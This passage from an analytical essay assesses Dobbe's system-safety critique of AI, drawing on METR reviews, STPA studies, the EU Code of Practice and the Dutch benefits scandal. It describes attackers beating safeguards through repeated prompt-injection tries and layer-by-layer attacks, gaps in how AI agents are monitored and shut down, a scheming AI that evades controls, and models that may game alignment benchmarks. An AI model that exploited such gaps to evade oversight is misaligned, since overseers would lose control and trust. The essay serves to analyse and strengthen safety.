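The *Second Key Update*, published in November 2025, nine months after the brief, gives considerable support to Dobbe's pessimism about post hoc mitigation. Developers had improved their safeguards, and the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards, was falling slightly. But sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If each try were independent and equally likely to work, its chance of success would be about 7 per cent. A safeguard that stops 93 per cent of attacks may look reliable, but it offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying. With only three tries, the attacker's chance would drop to about 19 per cent. The number of tries people get depends on how the operator runs the service.

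Developers put several safeguards in a row because each one has holes. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with slices of Swiss cheese, in which a danger gets through only where the holes line up. Three layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would let through one in a thousand if they failed independently. Kroll and colleagues regard the Swiss cheese model as outdated because it treats failures as random. Attackers look for the holes, and Bengio and colleagues themselves mention research in which attacks tailored to each layer defeated several in succession. Similarly, Ariane 5's spare computer did not help because it had the same fault as the first. Layers do help against ordinary mistakes and casual misuse, but their failure rates should not be multiplied as if the layers were independent.

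Organisations can also leave gaps in their own safeguards. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the company's disclosure that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. Improving the filter would not have fixed that. By late 2025 at least 12 companies had safety frameworks for their most advanced models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that even leading firms often have no system for linking incidents to their safety documents, and conclude that the overall effectiveness of the measures "remains uncertain".

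The best outside judgement of how much safety these measures add comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

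Their review was fairly light. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. Critics of system safety can point out that the argument rested mostly on a property of the models, their limited ability, while Dobbe can respond that developers did not add this property as a safeguard and are working hard to remove it. There is also no agreed way to check what would replace it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

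### Bigger models

Under the heading "Bigger is not better", Dobbe criticizes the belief in scaling, the idea that larger models trained with more computing power will be better. He cites scholars who think the idea is fundamentally flawed, and he objects to its environmental harm. He finds some hope in DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models did about as well as the leading ones on benchmarks while apparently needing much less computing power. He thinks clever design under constraints might lead to smaller models that are easier to make safe, though still inscrutable. He also expects efficiency to make AI cheaper and therefore more widely used, so total energy use might not fall.

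The heading has held up poorly as a view about capability. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) noted that AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Developers changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so these gains do not show how much size alone contributed. But the developers who bet on scale are still making progress. In October 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby advised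 concentrating on systems "only a little more powerful" than those of the day, which already looks too modest.

None of this makes the models safer, and Dobbe's heading is more convincing as a claim about safety. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, every gain in ability weakens that reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own argument on misalignment is that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale.

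Smaller models are not necessarily safer, though. Efficient methods also help developers who publish their weights, and Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that only a few companies can afford today may soon be available to anyone with a good computer, with no operator to limit the number of tries. The benefits office also has a reason not to choose a model by its size. A larger one may well write better letters, but the office would still have to find out how many of the remaining errors its staff catch.

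## The methods Dobbe recommends and how they have fared on AI

Dobbe says in his introduction that he will end with priorities for industry, civil society and politics, mainly in Europe, but the brief has no such list. His argument ends with a short section on "public interest AI", followed by pages about his lab and career. His recommendations are scattered through the earlier sections.

Dobbe wants engineers to derive a model's requirements from safety goals for the whole system, and to consider simpler models where safety is critical. He also wants them to look for hazards in the setting where people will use the model, for which he cites *From Silos to Systems* by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024). He wants organisational measures to supplement product standards, and affected people and professionals to have a say. He rarely specifies who should do these things or by when, which a system-safety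 engineer might object to.

### STPA in the benefits office

STPA, the most concrete of the methods, turns Leveson's model of controllers and feedback into a procedure. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide it into four steps in the *STPA Handbook*. The invented benefits office, where staff check letters drafted by a language model, can illustrate them.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a family losing its home or the public losing trust in the office. They then look for hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a family facing a demand for money it does not owe. Whether that family loses its home depends on its savings and its landlord, which the office doesn't control. The analysts turn the hazard into a safety constraint by stating that the office must not demand money people do not owe. They can add a fallback requiring the office to notice and withdraw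 any wrong demand before the family pays.

Next they draw the control structure. Managers set targets and staffing, a team leader can pause the letters, and caseworkers correct or release the model's drafts. Error counts, complaints and appeals should go back up as feedback. The drawing makes gaps easier to see, such as a missing arrow from the claimants to the team leader when complaints go to another department. Roles can also shift, so that if managers make caseworkers justify every change to a draft, the model in effect controls the caseworkers.

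In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could cause a hazard. It can do so in four ways, shown here for the team leader's power to pause the letters.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model starts miscalculating debts, and the team leader lets the letters go out |
| Harmful when taken | The pause also holds back letters that cancel earlier wrong demands |
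| Too early, too late or out of order | The pause comes after the post has collected the letters |
| Too long or too short | Letters resume before anyone has corrected the fault |

Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. The pause might come late because complaints take three weeks to reach the team leader, because the team leader knows that the model did well in tests and takes the complaints for excuses, or because only the director can approve a pause and is on holiday. The handbook also covers correct actions that have no effect, such as when the team leader pauses the letters in time but the printing firm has already downloaded them.

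Each scenario suggests a constraint. The software must hold back any letter whose sum differs from the one in the case file. Caseworkers must report a repeated error the same day. Managers must send complaints straight to the team leader, allow a pause without permission and accept the resulting loss of output. They also need a contract that lets them recall letters from the printer. Apart from the check on the sum, none of these constraints is about software, and testing the model's accuracy would not have suggested any of them.

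### What researchers found when they tried it

Rismani and colleagues asked whether the method works on AI, since most guidance on it concerns systems such as nuclear power plants. They analysed a linear model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Their evidence was uneven. For the sepsis model, they relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with its developers. For the insulin system, they met monthly with two researchers for eight months, and for the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

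The four steps carried over, but the authors had to adapt them. They widened the list of losses to include privacy and creativity. They also let a component change roles, because a sepsis alarm may only advise doctors in one hospital but control them in another that requires them to act on it. They added a kind of loss scenario that STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do and the safeguards lag behind. The steps were designed for parts that engineers specify, so *RL-STPA* (2026) also reinterprets them for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

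In the sepsis case, an audit of the alarm alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who misunderstands an alarm could still order the wrong test. The control diagram lets an analyst trace such a misdiagnosis to the training data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the model, or a combination. But the authors did not run another method on the same systems, so they can't show that it would have missed these hazards. An experienced nurse might have identified the misunderstood alarm as a hazard without any diagram.

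*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applied STPA to a real case resembling the benefits office example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Several divisions of the tax authority had entered fraud signals in one database by different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered or changed a signal. Suspected people also stayed on a monitoring list for 4.8 years on average. They faced extra checks, and until 2019 the authority also used the list to train the models that selected people for checking. At the debt collection centre, caseworkers thought a ticked box labelled "1x1" meant proven fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan, when it meant only that the case needed another look.

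This is a clear account of how ordinary office routines can ruin people. However, the authors already knew the outcome, and they took the figure of 4.8 years and the misread box from an earlier investigation by the accountants PwC. Like the accidents in Dobbe's 2022 chapter, the case doesn't show that the method would have worked in advance. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Altmeyer, Dobbe and Liem, 2026) has the same limitation. It examines a fraud-detection model that a large Dutch city no longer uses, and identifies five types of hazard that "could have occurred".

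For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve Dutch professionals who work with machine learning in government or supervise its use, and compared their answers with Leveson's concepts. They did not test STPA. The interviewees worried about complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and the complexity of the systems. Two described a citizen who kept suffering wrong decisions until all the agencies involved sat down together. The agency receiving the data had understood it differently from the agency supplying it. Others said that checklists make people stop thinking about safety.

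Four of Leveson's themes were missing or weak in the interviews: explicit safety goals and constraints, the inclusion of social causes in design, a worked-out control structure, and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues conclude that these deserve more attention. They may be right, but the interviewees were not experts in system safety, and the interviewers asked them broadly about risks and remedies, so some may have known about drift without mentioning it. Delfos and colleagues also treated agreement with the theory as support for it and missing themes as gaps in the professionals' thinking, so it is hard to see which answers would have counted against the theory.

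In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to the kind of company that the International AI Safety Report is mostly about. They modelled a generic AI developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

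One of these, STECA, looks for gaps in a plan before anyone builds the system. When applied to the companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, it revealed about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the control structure. For example, the documents described a power to pause or restrict the AI without naming anyone who holds it, though they did name someone who could expand its deployment. The STPA analysis found that an order to shut the agent down could come too late because the warning sat in a queue or the company's procedure was slow.

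With the third method, FRAM, analysts examine how a system can deteriorate while everybody does their job normally. For example, exceptions to the rules accumulate, or the company upgrades the model but leaves its monitors tuned to the old one. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. The agent's code also becomes part of the tests and baselines people later use to judge its work.

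Carlucci and colleagues caution that a power with no publicly named holder may have one inside the company, and that they had no operational data to confirm that any of the hazards occur. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls, which is a serious limitation if the worry is a scheming AI. Their findings are most useful as questions that an auditor could put to a real company. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) similarly concluded that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

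### More hazards found, but not fewer accidents

These studies show that people who use STPA on AI list hazards, many of which a test of the model would not reveal. None of the studies shows that STPA reduces accidents. The lists have some value, but a long one can include trivial hazards, and a company can file it without changing anything.

Outside AI, comparisons of STPA with other methods have had mixed results. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that brakes a car before a collision and got similar results. In FMEA, the older method, analysts go through the parts and ask how each could fail. By contrast, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than Functional Hazard Analysis, another established method.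 Both studies compare what analysts produced on paper. In a more convincing test, two teams would analyse the same AI system before its launch, one with STPA and one without, and seal their findings to be checked later against the incidents that happened.

The nearest thing to evidence that these methods prevent incidents is a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This hindsight estimate concerns the service's reliability, not AI safety. The pilot suggests that a large company can spare the labour, but a local benefits office may not have two such engineers. Carlucci and colleagues saved time by using language models to propose and sort loss scenarios, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios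 people consider.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the benefits office, the analysts defined the hazard as a demand for money that a family does not owe. But under the office's rules, a family that forgot a signature does owe the money, in full and within a week. An analyst could follow every step correctly and never question that rule. A claimant taking part in the analysis would probably have objected to the definition immediately, which is a good practical reason to give affected people a say, as Dobbe wants. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. This should help, provided somebody has the authority to act on the disagreements.

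Open-ended uses are harder to analyse. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead analysed the making and publishing of a particular output, such as a storyboard, which in effect turned a general-purpose system into a specific one. The developer of a popular chatbot can't do that for every use. It can analyse its own training, testing and release and leave the rest to the hospital or benefits office, but then neither knows both the model and the workplace. STPA can show that information is missing between them, but it can't make either of them supply it.

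### Product standards and the Code of Practice

Governments can require organisations to share such information. Dobbe hoped the EU's Code of Practice would go some way towards this, because he considers the AI Act's product-safety standards too technical to be enough. He adds that large technology companies would benefit from one-size-fits-all certification of their general-purpose systems, and cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that found the European standards bodies heavily skewed towards the industry.

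His criticism is fair of the standards but less fair of the Act as a whole. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. These duties come closer to what Dobbe wants. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The delay gives companies and agencies time to prepare, but leaves people who depend on them without those protections for longer.

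The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, five months after the brief. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter covers only models the Act considers capable of posing systemic risk. Developers who sign agree to evaluate these models and reduce their risks, taking account of the software a model may be built into. They also agree to assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company, provide the necessary resources, report serious incidents and protect staff who raise concerns.

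The Code is more organisational than Dobbe feared when he criticised its drafters for splitting technical and non-technical measures. It still places its duties on the developer, so it does little about a benefits office that trusts its chatbot too much. Carlucci and colleagues also find that the Code does not define loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight. They want regulators to collect figures on how controls work in practice, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, or the amount of AI-written code per human reviewer. These figures could reveal drift that a written safety framework would not. Companies would publish summaries and give auditors the full data in confidence.

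### Aviation and "public interest AI"

Dobbe argues that system safety should be central to "public interest AI" because safety management led people to trust aircraft, and he makes similar claims about cars, energy and medical devices. He also thinks the same methods can promote fairness, privacy and access, since these too depend on how people and technology work together.

Aviation shows that a dangerous technology can become very safe when engineers, companies and regulators keep learning from accidents. But everyone agrees that a plane crash is an accident, and Rismani and colleagues, Dobbe among them, point out that there is no such agreement about the harms of AI. An official may consider a strict fraud model a success while a claimant considers it a disaster, and a control diagram can't be used to determine which of them is right.

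Airlines also have a commercial reason to be safe, because frightened passengers can choose not to fly, whereas people who need benefits can't go to another office. Safety-critical industries such as aviation already have their own regulators, liability rules and standards, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes, while general-purpose AI spans all these sectors. Even good institutions can decay. Delfos and colleagues quote the congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by a regulator that the industry had captured.

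A trusted technology may still not be in the public interest. Passengers can rightly trust an aircraft whose emissions harm people who never fly, and Dobbe worries about the environmental harm AI does. His stronger argument is about power. If safety work makes organisations state which harms they will not accept and who must prevent them, outsiders can contest those commitments. That would have been valuable to the Dutch families whom officials wrongly treated as fraudsters.

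Some of the people Dobbe was criticising held similar views. Stephen Casper, a technical safety researcher, helped write the 2025 report. In an essay that March, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, he argued that safety is a lasting task for institutions, not a technical problem that researchers can solve once. Dobbe would agree, but he puts more weight on methods for analysing particular systems, while Casper stresses the institutions that must keep doing the work. The studies of STPA suggest that the methods need such institutions, since nobody at an AI company had to answer the questions that Carlucci and colleagues raised.
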